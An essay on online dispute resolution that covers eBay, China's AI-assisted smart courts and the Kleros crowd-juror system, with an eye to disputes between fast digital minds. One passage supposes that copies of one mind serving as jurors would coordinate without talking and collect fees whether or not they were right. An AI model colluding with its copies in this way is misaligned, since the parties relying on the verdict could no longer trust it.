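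The European Union's ODR platform, by contrast, attracted many visitors but almost no cases. A shopper could use it to ask a trader to take a dispute to an approved outside body, but the dispute could go no further unless the trader agreed. According to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), two to three million people visited the site each year, few of them filed a complaint, and traders responded positively to only 2 percent of the complaints. That left about 200 cases a year across the EU. The EU concluded that the platform was not worth its cost, stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed it on 20 July.

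An eBay seller has much more reason to respond. On its Canadian site, eBay warns sellers that it may refund the buyer at the seller's expense, without requiring the item back, if the seller does not answer a return request within three business days.

### Why eBay could handle so many cases

eBay could handle so many disputes partly because it controlled the money, but also because the disputes were unusually easy to process. Rule puts the average amount at stake at $100. Few people would pay $30 to argue about $50, so eBay charged no fee for ordinary disputes and covered the cost with revenue from the business it retained. People also accept imperfect decisions more easily when the sums are small, because a wrong decision rarely ruins anyone.

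The disputes fell into a few types, and the platform already had most of the evidence, including the listing, the payment and the messages. Because eBay saw so many similar cases, it could also prevent some of them. Buyers and sellers often argued about who should pay for return postage, so eBay began asking sellers to state their terms in the listing. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30 percent in the next quarter. This is a small example of what Thompson calls the contracting effect, in which clearer terms reduce disputes.

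Digital minds that trade digital goods could meet several of these conditions. In the survey dispute, the platform could hold the payment and check its own delivery log. The case would be harder if the buyer admitted receiving a file but said it was worthless, which is the digital version of "not as described". Some disputes between digital minds would not fit a form, such as whether a copy of a mind must pay the original's debts.

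### eBay's deadlines for a fast mind

eBay gives a seller three business days to resolve a complaint before either party can ask it to step in. It then normally answers within 48 hours, and the loser has 30 days to appeal with new information. The eBay guide for sellers says that the final decision usually takes another 48 hours. For a mind at k = 1,000, these periods become:

| Stage | Clock time | Subjective time |
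|---|---|---|
| Seller's response | 3 business days | At least 8 years |
| eBay's decision | 48 hours | 5.5 years |
| Time allowed for an appeal | 30 days | 82 years |
| Decision on the appeal | 48 hours | 5.5 years |

A case without an appeal could therefore last almost 14 subjective years, and one that used the full time at every stage would last about a century. Hardly any of this is computing time. eBay chose these periods for people who sleep, take weekends off and need time to find receipts. If both parties and the decider ran at k = 1,000, a response period of three subjective days would last a little over four minutes of clock time.

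### What the record leaves out

Neither eBay nor PayPal appears to have published how often its decisions are wrong, and at this volume even a low error rate would mean a great many mistakes. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Tsurel and colleagues, who trained a model on 72,023 eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 to predict whether staff had ruled for the buyer or the seller. It predicted the ruling in 96 percent of cases without an appeal, 88 percent of those with one appeal and 80 percent of those with two. (The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 86 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, since about four-fifths of the cases had no appeal.)

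A model that agrees with staff is not necessarily right. About a fifth of the disputes involved at least one appeal, and in many of the appealed cases that the model mispredicted, a second employee had reversed the first, sometimes after seeing new evidence. eBay assigned only one person to each case because, according to one team leader, agreement between employees "would be high", but Tsurel and colleagues do not report a test of this. They also left out partial refunds, settlements and cases that one side lost by not replying, so the data cover only disputes with a clear winner.

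Their examples show why simple rules struggled with the harder cases. One buyer said the box for a $143 BlackBerry phone had arrived empty. The employee ruled for the seller after finding that the buyer had eight open claims about empty boxes, all for similar items. Another buyer complained that a "large" bag was too small and lost because the listing gave its exact measurements. Language models can now read listings and messages like these, so eBay's old division between simple and hard cases is a poor guide to what software could handle today.

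Losers may also learn little about why they lost. PayPal allows appeals only on new information, and one of its listed reasons for refusing an appeal is that the party just wants to know why it denied the claim. That may be tolerable for a $100 purchase, but a party with more at stake would usually expect reasons.

The platform also has its own interest in the outcome. Rule's 2010 slides describe eBay as a neutral third party because it neither buys nor sells. In 2017, he wrote that users rarely see it as impartial, since it sets their fees, can suspend their accounts and decides which listings to promote. He also thinks sellers have a systematic advantage because they use the system repeatedly. A platform that judged its dispute system by customers' later spending, as his 2012 study did, would have a reason to favour the customers most likely to leave.

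eBay tried bringing in outsiders. When car sellers complained that buyers were using the threat of bad reviews to extract money, it sent those cases to three independent firms in rotation. Under the UDRP, the trademark owner chooses the provider, and Rule says that cases went to whichever one seemed friendliest to trademark owners. Rotation was meant to remove that incentive. eBay also built a "community court", in which trusted users with no connection to the parties voted on a dispute and eBay enforced the majority's decision, an approach that Chinese platforms have used too.

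Buyers can also take a dispute to their bank or card issuer, which PayPal says will decide it instead of the platform. If one company held a digital mind's money and also ran the hardware it lived on, the mind might have nowhere else to take a complaint, and would have much more to fear from a suspended account than an eBay user does.

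## China's smart courts

eBay could choose which disputes to handle, and the worst it could do to a loser was take a payment or close an account. State courts have to hear the cases that the law sends them, and some of their judgments cost people their homes or their freedom. China has rebuilt its courts around software on a scale that probably no other country has matched. Officials call the results smart courts, meaning courts whose filing, hearings, research and drafting run through shared software, increasingly AI.

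The main motive for smart courts was a shortage of judges. According to *China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021), the courts' annual caseload grew 27-fold between 1978 and 2015, to 16.7 million, while the number of judges roughly tripled. In 2015 the courts also stopped screening civil claims before accepting them, after which filings rose even faster. A reform then removed judges whom the authorities considered unqualified, so there were fewer judges from 2017. By 2025, courts were taking in about 37.5 million trial and enforcement matters a year, according to Zhu and Finder in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*.

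### From published judgments to language models

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, began by publishing judgments. Until 2012 most of them existed only on paper, and outsiders could rarely see them. In July 2013 the court opened China Judgments Online, a free website that eventually collected more than 84 million case files. Readers could compare how different judges had treated similar cases, and developers later used the judgments to train software.

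The first internet court opened in 2017 in Hangzhou, the home city of the online retailer Alibaba. Two more opened in Beijing and Guangzhou in September 2018. All three hear disputes that arise online and conduct almost the whole case online. Ordinary courts adopted speech recognition for transcripts and, from January 2018, a tool that finds similar cases. *China's E-Justice Revolution* describes the tool as too crude to be useful at the time and unpopular with judges.

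Language models could do much more. Shenzhen's courts began using one on 28 June 2024, and two years later it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system from the start. By September 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing its functions on a national platform, according to Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a provincial broadcaster's report.

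### An online sale in an internet court

Suppose a woman in Hangzhou pays 900 yuan on a shopping platform for a jacket that turns out to be fake, and the seller refuses a refund. Her claim belongs in the internet court. Rules in force since November 2025 keep contract disputes from shopping platforms there, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction*. They also add disputes over data ownership and virtual property, as China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025) reports. The survey dispute between two digital minds might well fall under the same rules if its parties were people. (No single court necessarily uses every tool described below.)

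She files online, and software sorts her documents, fills in the case record and suggests how to reach the seller. Serving notice used to take up to 80 percent of clerks' time in some places, and it could take three months if the court had to resort to a public announcement. Courts can now send many documents by text message or email. Some locked the recipient's phone until they confirmed receipt, which critics compared to a computer virus.

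The buyer may have saved the seller's listing as evidence through a court-run blockchain. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the saved page and stores it in a chain of records, with copies at several institutions. The court can later recompute the hash, and if anyone has altered the page, the new hash will not match the stored one. Saving a page this way costs about one yuan, while a notary's fee could be as much as the buyer might win in a small case. But a matching hash proves only that the page has not changed since she saved it. The judge still has to decide whether the page was genuine and what it shows about the sale.

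The judge hears both sides by video while software produces the transcript. Leng (2025), in *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace*, describes a civil case in Hangzhou in which the judge read a file that software had organised, then held an online hearing and reached a verdict 20 minutes later. A language model drafted the judgment, and the judge checked it, signed it and emailed it to the parties. This account comes from a state-run newspaper, and the case is presumably a showcase. If the seller appeals, an ordinary court will usually hear the case. If the seller doesn't pay, the court has to find the seller's money because, unlike eBay, it was not holding the payment.

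In this process, software does most of the clerical work and writes the first draft, while the judge runs the hearing, weighs the evidence and decides who wins. An Alibaba subsidiary supplies technology to the Hangzhou court, and Alibaba is a party to most of the online disputes the court resolves. This gives the court an impartiality problem similar to eBay's.

### Recommended cases, alerts and drafts

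Earlier judgments do not bind Chinese judges, so similar cases can end differently, and the Supreme People's Court wanted more consistency. Its 2018 tool compares a new case with old ones by the type of claim or charge, the main facts, the issues in dispute and the law that applies. In the jacket case, it should find other sales of fake clothing and show what those buyers received. Official media put its accuracy at 63.7 percent overall and 85.5 percent for the ten most common types of case. A judge with an unusual case would therefore have received many irrelevant suggestions, though the tools have presumably improved since.

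Shanghai's "206" system recommends similar criminal cases and predicts the sentence. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) explains that developers trained it on past verdicts and that it uses more than 50 variables, including whether the victim has forgiven the suspect and the suspect's employment history. Prosecutors may show suspects the prediction to encourage a guilty plea.

Once a judge has drafted a ruling, software compares it with the outcomes of similar earlier cases and issues a deviation alert if it departs from them. The judge then has to explain the difference, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). Luo adds in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify the departure to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms automatically propose a correction. Judges can still reach an unusual result, but it takes more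 work, and those with hundreds of cases a year have little time for it.

An alert that a draft judgment is unusual would be useful if the judge had misplaced a decimal point and awarded the buyer ten times the normal compensation. But the software would issue the same alert if the judge were the first to notice that the normal compensation made no sense for a new kind of product, so an alert doesn't show that the draft is wrong.

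Machine drafting is the newest of the three tools, and Shenzhen's system is the best documented. The Shenzhen court assigned 11 judges to work on it full-time with an AI company. They took a general Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, judgments and legal scholarship. The system summarises the facts from both sides' papers, identifies what they disagree about and suggests questions for the hearing. Its main function is to draft the reasons for the judgment. While drafting, it looks up the law in an official database, which makes it less likely to invent statutes.

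Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a fixed sequence in which the judge decides who should win, the model writes reasons for that result, and the judge revises them. Other courts are experimenting with giving software more of the decision. Luo describes platforms that draft the whole judgment, including the verdict, from templates, a practice that judges at one court in Jiangsu province called "multiple-choice justice".

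### What the courts report

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court announced in a social media post that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (50 percent) more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The court credits its AI system, but there was no control group of similar judges working without it, so we can't tell how much of the increase AI caused.

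Shenzhen's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The court's post implies 495 cases per judge in 2024, but China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) gave an average of nearly 600 for the city's 1,173 judges. From a starting point of 600, the increase to 744 would be only 24 percent. At 744 cases each, 1,173 judges would have handled about 870,000 cases in 2025 alone, but the system assisted in only a little over 600,000 in two years. Unless the number of judges has fallen sharply, many of the cases in the average apparently never went through the system.

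An earlier claim has a similar problem. From July to September 2024, just after the launch, civil and commercial judges resolved 49 cases a month each, up from 33 a year earlier. That is a 48.5 percent increase per judge, but the total number of cases resolved rose only 31 percent. If both figures compare the same periods, about 12 percent fewer judges handled the cases, which may partly explain why each judge resolved more.

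The same China Daily article also reports that preparing a document in Shenzhen now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour. In Suzhou, 655 judges used a "judicial assistant" in 132,000 cases from January 2024. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025) cites the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, for the claim that AI there halved the time spent on reviewing files and drafting in most cases. The article does not explain how the time was measured, and again there was no control group.

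The Hangzhou Internet Court's statistics are older but include how long the parties waited. In the court's first year, to August 2018, the average hearing lasted 28 minutes, compared with two hours for ordinary civil cases, and the average case took 38 days from filing to closure, compared with 76. Online sales disputes are probably simpler than most civil cases, so they might have been quicker in any court. Hangzhou's 20 judges decided 10,391 cases that year without using a language model. That is about 520 each, more than Shenzhen's court reports per judge for 2024. It seems that simple, similar cases can raise a judge's output as much as AI does.

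Many disputes never reach a judge. The Institute of Law also reported that mediation resolved more than 12.18 million disputes in 2024, and that local staff resolved over 2.51 million online through a platform linking courts to village committees, neighbourhood committees and mediation bodies. But people did the mediating, so these totals are weak evidence of how fast software could settle a dispute alone.

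Wu and Lin come closest to a proper comparison, using data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases with AI assistance took 23 percent less time than those without it. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without it. Cases were not randomly assigned to use AI, so prosecutors may have used the system more in routine ones. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the sentences were better, because the 206 system also advises judges, who may have seen the same predictions.

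### Only a judge may decide

In its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), China's Supreme People's Court said that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, the judge remains responsible, and users may decline to use it. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this position in his annual report on 9 March 2026, saying that AI must keep its "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

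Liu expects the sequence he observed in Shenzhen to last at least another ten years. One of his reasons is that AI cannot yet judge facts or understand complex evidence, though this may soon change because models are improving fast. His other reason is that Chinese judges answer for the quality of their decisions for life, which would be a reason to keep them in charge even if software became better at judging.

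The 2022 rules set no standard for how carefully a judge must check a draft. Under them, a judge who reads the reasons once and signs has made the decision just as much as one who rewrites them completely. According to Yicai, some people inside the courts worry that a draft could influence the outcome while still counting as assistance. In a survey that Yicai cites, fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

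The courts have been stricter with litigants. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that parties who use AI to prepare filings must disclose it and check the laws and cases they cite, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. But Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

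### Consistency or conformity

Supporters of smart courts can point to real benefits. Heavy workloads have driven some judges out of the profession, and software can take over much of the routine work. One senior judge told Liu that even a judge who writes everything down can miss details in complicated company cases, whereas the AI retains them. Judges who handle small loans found the system less useful because their cases need little reasoning. Parties save the cost of travelling to court, and cheap digital evidence makes small claims worth bringing. If similar cases also end in similar ways, the result depends less on which judge hears them. Wu and Lin's data suggest that the 206 system made sentences more consistent and reduced arbitrary detention.

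Luo accepts that the courts were overloaded but thinks the reforms also serve to control judges, whose discretion the Communist Party has long regarded as a political risk. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo found that court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. The authorities can therefore change how judges decide cases without announcing a new rule.

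The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions partly support this reading. They list similar-case tools and drafting tools as help with cases, but put deviation alerts under court management, alongside tools for preventing corruption. Zhu and Finder note that the national platform allows supervision of each case from start to finish, and that Zhang Jun has promoted having senior court leaders review judges' work.

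*Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas 2024), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, examines two such oversight platforms, in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin. It describes them as drawing justice into a "digital iron cage", after the sociologist Max Weber's image of people trapped by bureaucratic rules. Papagianneas worked mainly from documents, which are better evidence of what the platforms let court leaders do than of how often judges give in. Luo also did fieldwork, but he gives no figures for how often judges change a draft after an alert.

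Published judgments could help settle the question, since outsiders could check whether rulings have become more alike and who has benefited. But the number courts put online each year fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then rose to 11 million in 2025. Since January 2024 the courts have also had a database that only their staff can search.

Courts also have to decide when the judge should see the AI's answer. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who see a recommended sentence first are reluctant to depart from it, and therefore suggest that judges form an opinion before consulting the software. Shenzhen's judges already work in that order. But Liu and Li suspect this creates another problem, because a judge who starts with the wrong answer then receives a well-written argument for it. Judges who write their own reasons have a chance to notice that the argument doesn't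 work. Liu and Li tested this in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence.

Unusual cases seem to do worst under these systems. Litigants told Luo that keyword-based filing software may reject claims that don't fit a known type, and alerts discourage judges from treating such claims differently. Digital minds would probably bring many disputes with no close precedent, and a court that relied on similar human cases could make the same mistake in all of them.

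### What a human signature costs a fast mind

At k = 1,000, the Hangzhou court's average of 38 days would be about 104 subjective years, and the 28-minute hearing would take up only 19 subjective days of that. The rest went on notice, preparation, waiting for a date and everything else outside the hearing, so abolishing the hearing would hardly have shortened the case.

If a court removed all of that other delay, only the judge's work would remain. A Shenzhen judge who works 2,000 hours a year and handles 744 cases has an average of 2.7 hours for each. Parties at k = 1,000 would experience that as 16 weeks, even though the judge already has an AI system to draft the reasons. Faster drafting could shorten the wait, but not below the time the judge needs to read and think.

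If a human judge spent five minutes checking each draft, the wait would fall to a few subjective days, but five minutes is too little time to check the evidence in most cases, so the software would in effect decide them. An emulation of a human judge running as fast as the parties would avoid this trade-off, but the law would have to let it bear responsibility for the judgment.

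## Paid crowd jurors on blockchains

Chinese courts keep a human judge in charge so that somebody answers for each ruling. Kleros, a private dispute system that opened in 2018, pays strangers on the internet to decide cases instead of using judges, and it takes money from jurors who vote for the losing side. Its founders have tried to arrange the payments so that even a selfish juror will vote honestly.

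Kleros runs mainly on Ethereum and related blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. These blockchains can also run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A smart contract can check whether a deadline has passed, but it needs an outside decision on questions like whether a market survey was any good.

### From escrow to verdict

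*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) sets out Kleros's rules. Suppose the buyer in the survey dispute had put the payment into a Kleros escrow contract instead of sending it to the seller. The contract names Kleros as arbiter from the start and lists the rulings that jurors can choose from, such as refunding the buyer or paying the seller. It also fixes the size of the first jury and the specialised court that will supply it. If the buyer is happy with the survey, the seller gets the money and no jurors are involved. If they disagree, either can raise a dispute, which freezes the money while both sides submit evidence.

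To become a juror, a person locks up, or "stakes", some of Kleros's own token, PNK, in one of its courts. Kleros draws jurors at random in proportion to their stakes. Someone who has staked 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens staked in a court has a 20 percent chance at each seat and may get two votes on the same jury. This favours the rich, but Kleros cannot tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one. If every account had the same chance, a cheat could open thousands to get more seats. Drawing by stake prevents this because splitting a stake between accounts doesn't improve the odds.

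Jurors vote in two steps so they can't copy each other. Each juror first submits a hash, a short code computed from the vote, a random number and the juror's address. When voting closes, the jurors publish their votes and random numbers, and the contract checks that these produce the same hashes. It then counts the votes and moves the money. Jurors who never reveal their votes lose at least as much as those who vote for the losing side. A juror can still publish the random number early to prove how they voted, though Kleros has planned a special court to punish this.

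### What a juror gains or loses

Each vote puts a deposit, D, at risk, which is a fixed share of the court's minimum stake. If the minimum is worth $100 and the share is 20 percent, D is $20. Jurors who voted for the final winner divide the fees for their round, plus the deposits of those who did not. With M jurors, a fee of f for each and c jurors on the winning side, each winning juror gains

*(Mf + (M − c)D) / c*

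and each losing juror loses D. Suppose that three jurors with one vote each hear the survey case, f is $10 and D is $20. (Kleros pays the fees and deposits in different currencies, but dollars keep the sums simple.)

| How the other two voted | Juror voted for the final winner | Juror voted for the final loser |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the final winner | +$10 | −$20 |
| One each way | +$25 | −$20 |
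| Both for the final loser | +$70 | −$20 |

If two jurors vote to refund the buyer, one votes to pay the seller and nobody appeals, the buyer gets the money back. The two jurors in the majority split the $30 in fees and the dissenter's $20, receiving $25 each.

The $70 in the last row is possible only if a later jury reverses the verdict, because a juror whose two colleagues vote the other way is in the minority.

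### Appeals

Each appeal goes to a new jury with twice as many jurors as the last one, plus one.

| Round | Jurors | Fees at $10 each | Votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing | 3 | $30 | 2 |
| First appeal | 7 | $70 | 4 |
| Second appeal | 15 | $150 | 8 |
| Third appeal | 31 | $310 | 16 |

The last round's verdict determines what jurors in every round earn. Suppose the seller appeals and the jury of seven decides that the survey did arrive. The first jury's dissenter then collects all $30 of that round's fees, plus the other two jurors' deposits of $20 each. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives jurors a reason to vote against other jurors they expect to be wrong, if they also expect an appeal.

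Whether an appeal is worthwhile depends on who pays for it. Under the simplest rule, the appellant pays the new jurors and isn't refunded even after winning, so small claims are rarely worth appealing. Other contracts make both sides put up the fees and an extra stake, and a side that doesn't pay loses by default. A rich loser could keep appealing until a poor winner can't pay, so Kleros lets outsiders fund the poorer side in return for a share of the opponent's stake if that side wins. This should work when the right answer is clear. In a close case, outsiders may fund neither side, because the jurors' fees have to come out of somebody's stake.

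An appeal may move from a specialised court to a more general one, which is harder to corrupt but whose jurors know less about the subject. Under the policy of Kleros's General Court, jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack. This protects specialists from being overruled by people who don't understand the work, but it may also let their honest mistakes stand.

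### Jurors who don't read the evidence

A juror could save time by guessing. To see when this pays, let p be the chance that a juror who studies the case votes for the eventual winner, and let t be the chance for one who guesses. Studying the case costs e in time and effort. If the other jurors all study it and reach their views independently, the average gains from studying and guessing are

*studying: (f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e*

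*guessing: (t/p)(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D*

Kleros is meant to make jurors gain money on average if they study the case and lose money if they toss a coin. With the same fee and deposit as before, p = 0.9, and e = $5, a juror gains an average of $4.97 by studying and loses an average of $3.35 by tossing a coin.

But guessers can often do better than by flipping a coin. If the court sides with sellers 80 percent of the time, a juror who always votes for the seller gains $6.64, more than a juror who does the work. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* suggests this could happen in practice. For the paper, three people from Kleros gave language models 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange, that Kleros jurors had already decided. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, and they found Claude closer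 to the human jurors. If Claude was closer, Lemon probably won most of the cases, and a juror could have done well by voting for it every time.

Raising the deposit to $80 would make that strategy slightly unprofitable at t = 0.8. But a deposit large enough to deter guessers in easy cases can drive careful jurors away from hard ones. Suppose a case is so hard that even careful jurors have only a 60 percent chance of matching the final verdict. They gain an average of $3.08 with the $20 deposit but lose an average of $0.76 with the $80 deposit, and two times in five they lose the full $80.

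In 2025, Kleros researchers addressed this problem by studying payment rules from a field called peer prediction. These rules use other jurors' assessments to judge how clear a case is, and put less of the stake at risk when it is unclear. The researchers say their results suggest that this would be fairer to cautious jurors without weakening security. But because the rules rely on jurors' own assessments to measure difficulty, jurors might learn to make cases look harder than they are.

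### Bribes and large token holders

Lesaege and colleagues concede that buying two votes out of three may be cheap, but they point out that the victim can appeal. The briber then has to buy four votes out of seven, then eight out of 15, and so on. Most bribers would presumably give up, but only if the victim or an outside funder keeps paying for appeals.

A cleverer bribe may cost nothing. In what Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called a p + epsilon attack, the briber promises to pay jurors only if the bribed side loses. Suppose the seller never sent the survey, and publicly promises $31 to every juror who votes for the seller if the buyer wins anyway. Leaving appeals aside, each juror now faces these payoffs:

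| How the other two vote | Vote for the buyer | Vote for the seller, no bribe | Vote for the seller, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the buyer | +$10 | −$20 | +$11 |
| One each way | +$25 | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both for the seller | −$20 | +$10 | +$10 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror never does worse by voting for the seller than for the buyer, and does better whenever the other two jurors vote the same way. If all three reason like this, the seller wins unanimously and owes them nothing. The attack is named after the promise to pay the normal payoff, p, plus a small extra amount, epsilon.

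Appeals make the attack more expensive. If a juror expects the other two to take the bribe and the buyer to win on appeal, an honest vote is worth $70. The promised bribe would then have to exceed $90 to cover that $70 and the lost deposit. If all three jurors accepted it and the buyer won on appeal, the seller would owe them more than $270 in total. *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review whose authors include Kleros staff, adds that sharing out lost deposits also raises the cost, because honest jurors earn more from a narrow win than they would from a fixed reward. Another proposed defence is for jurors to accept the bribe only some of the time, so that the attack sometimes fails and the briber has to pay.

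These defences are plausible, but the first relies on jurors believing that an appeal will come and succeed. Kleros tested the attack on users of an early pilot called Doges on Trial. *Decentralized justice* says it is not yet known how resistance varies over longer periods and with other groups of jurors.

Someone could also buy a large share of the tokens. If each seat is a separate draw, a person with a quarter of a court's stake has a 16 percent chance of controlling a jury of three, 7 percent for a jury of seven and about 0.1 percent for a jury of 31. But larger juries help an attacker who has more than half of the stake. With 60 percent, the chance rises from 65 percent on a jury of three to about 87 percent on a jury of 31.

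Lesaege and colleagues reply that buying half the tokens would drive up their price, and that using them to corrupt the court would then destroy their value. Honest holders could also "fork" Kleros by starting a copy in which the attacker's tokens are worthless, but this would not undo the ruling that prompted the fork. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, say that wealthier participants frequently dominate juror pools. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how close any court is to a takeover.

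### Whether the obvious answer is the true one

All these payments reward agreement. They produce correct verdicts only if jurors expect each other to vote for the truth.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not confer. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. An answer people choose when they need to match each other without talking is called a Schelling point. Buterin applied the idea to voting, with the truth as the Schelling point. If you ask a crowd whether it rained in Paris this morning and pay those who match the majority, each person expects the others to tell the truth and so does the same.

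But people chose Grand Central because it was famous, and the question had no correct answer. In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Horst Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel warn of "phony focal points", where jurors converge on a shared prejudice or mistake because each expects the others to hold it. The system pays jurors in a stable majority even if that majority is entirely wrong.

In the survey case, suppose the delivery log shows that a file arrived on time, but a careful juror notices that its figures come from a survey done years earlier. The juror can expect to profit from voting for the buyer only if enough other jurors, now or on appeal, are likely to notice too. Otherwise, voting for the seller is more profitable, because everyone will see the log. The buyer can reduce the risk of a wrong ruling by pointing out the old figures, so the risk is probably greatest when a problem takes expertise to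 understand or neither party has spotted it.

A critic named Tan similarly objected that jurors will settle on the simplest answer and not the most correct one. In a reply on Cyberjustice's *Kleros*, the company said that jurors working independently should be able to recognise the fairer option in the questions it usually receives, and that its current disputes don't depend much on jurors' cultural backgrounds. This defence is reasonable for its present caseload but weaker for disputes about what a vague contract required.

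*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was conjecture. Measuring it would require cases with known answers, or at least an independent panel that judged the same evidence without being paid to agree. Using larger juries doesn't remove the need for this measurement, because the same misleading evidence can fool every juror.

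Digital minds would make this problem worse in one respect, because copies of the same mind know how the others think and can coordinate without talking. A jury of copies would nearly always agree and collect its fees, whether or not it was right. In the Lemon cases, ChatGPT and Claude received the same instructions and still leaned differently, which suggests that a jury of ChatGPT copies would have a different Schelling point from a jury of Claudes. Kleros has opened a court for AI jurors, the Automated Curation Court, and has run test cases in it. It has also planned human courts that limit each person to one vote, using a register called Proof of Humanity, but a mind that can copy itself would need some other limit.

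### What Kleros has been used for

By 2023, Kleros had decided more than 1,500 disputes, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). A similar system, Aragon Court, had decided fewer than 50. In 2025 alone, WIPO's human experts handled four times as many domain-name disputes as the total Kleros had decided by 2023. Kleros's cases included escrow and insurance claims, but also many disputes over whether an entry met a curated list's rules.

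Disputes over list entries still make up much of Kleros's work. Kleros reports that its Curation Court had 508 disputes by the end of 2025, 235 of them that year. Lemon had sent Kleros nearly 120 customer complaints in total. In Argentina, the city of Junín's consumer protection office had used it for nearly 15 cases, and a pilot supported by Mendoza's supreme court had produced three. Checking an entry against written rules is probably easier than deciding whether a seller did good work, so the total number of cases is weak evidence of how the system would handle the survey dispute.

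Kleros's update on the year gives no figure for how often appeals overturn earlier verdicts, but outsiders could calculate it because jurors publish their votes on a blockchain. The rate would be useful, though a low one could mean either that first juries are usually right or that appeals cost too much.

Kleros 2.0 has been running in beta since November 2024 on Arbitrum One, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. It can process disputes in batches, keep votes private using another network, and apply different voting and payment rules to different kinds of cases. The peer-prediction rules could become one of these options.

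Kleros may also get more consumer cases from Argentina. In August 2025 the country's consumer protection authority issued Resolution 893/2025, which lets private organisations act as consumer ombudsmen whose rulings can become legally binding. Kleros says this gives it legal force comparable to that of a court. By its own description of the rule, however, the government must first accept the organisation, the company must opt in and the consumer must agree to the result. A consumer who loses has little reason to agree, so the rule seems most useful for enforcing decisions against companies.

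### Whether a crowd's decision is an award

An arbitration award is valuable because courts in other countries will enforce it. More than 170 jurisdictions recognise foreign awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Kleros has claimed that its process "fits within the structures and frameworks of a legally binding arbitration protocol". In a footnote to its long paper, however, Kleros says that it uses the word "arbitration" informally and that the legal status of its decisions is a subject of research.

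In June 2026, Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel argued on the Oxford law faculty's blog that these decisions are not awards. One of their reasons is that many disputes have no Schelling point, since the parties would have settled and saved the cost of a hearing if the right answer were obvious. This seems too strong, because a seller who has sent nothing may still fight in the hope that the jurors are careless or the buyer gives up. Some of eBay's disputes were simple enough to decide by checking a tracking number.

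Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel also argue that Kleros's jurors are predicting rather than judging, an argument that would hold even if the jurors were always right. A juror has a financial reason to ask which outcome other jurors will choose, whereas an arbitrator has to ask which outcome the facts and the law best justify. Members of a tribunal also test each other's reasoning, and even a sole arbitrator normally has to write down reasons that others can criticise. Kleros hides votes until the end and counts them without weighing the arguments behind them.

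Defenders could answer that people's motives are often mixed. A human arbitrator may also wonder what colleagues will accept or whether a ruling will win future appointments, and we usually still call the ruling an award. But arbitrators are expected to resist such thoughts, whereas Kleros designs its payments around them. Its court policies may ask jurors to justify their votes, but Lesaege and colleagues admit that it is hard to distinguish a real explanation from random text using software. The objection about reasons therefore seems harder to answer than the one about motives.

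Whether the jurors' decision counts as an arbitration award matters less when the money is already in escrow, because the contract pays the winner without help from a court. It matters when the loser has to hand over something the contract doesn't control. It may also matter afterwards, since without a valid award the loser could ask an ordinary court to hear the whole dispute again. Digital minds with their own legal system could define an award however they liked, but they would still have to decide whether a losing party deserves reasons for the decision.

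### Token votes and unpaid juries

UMA, another crowd system, settles disputes without drawing a paid jury for Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the process. Someone proposes the result of an event and puts down a bond. If nobody challenges the result within a set period, it becomes final. If somebody does, the question can go to a vote of everyone who holds UMA's token, in which larger holders get more votes.

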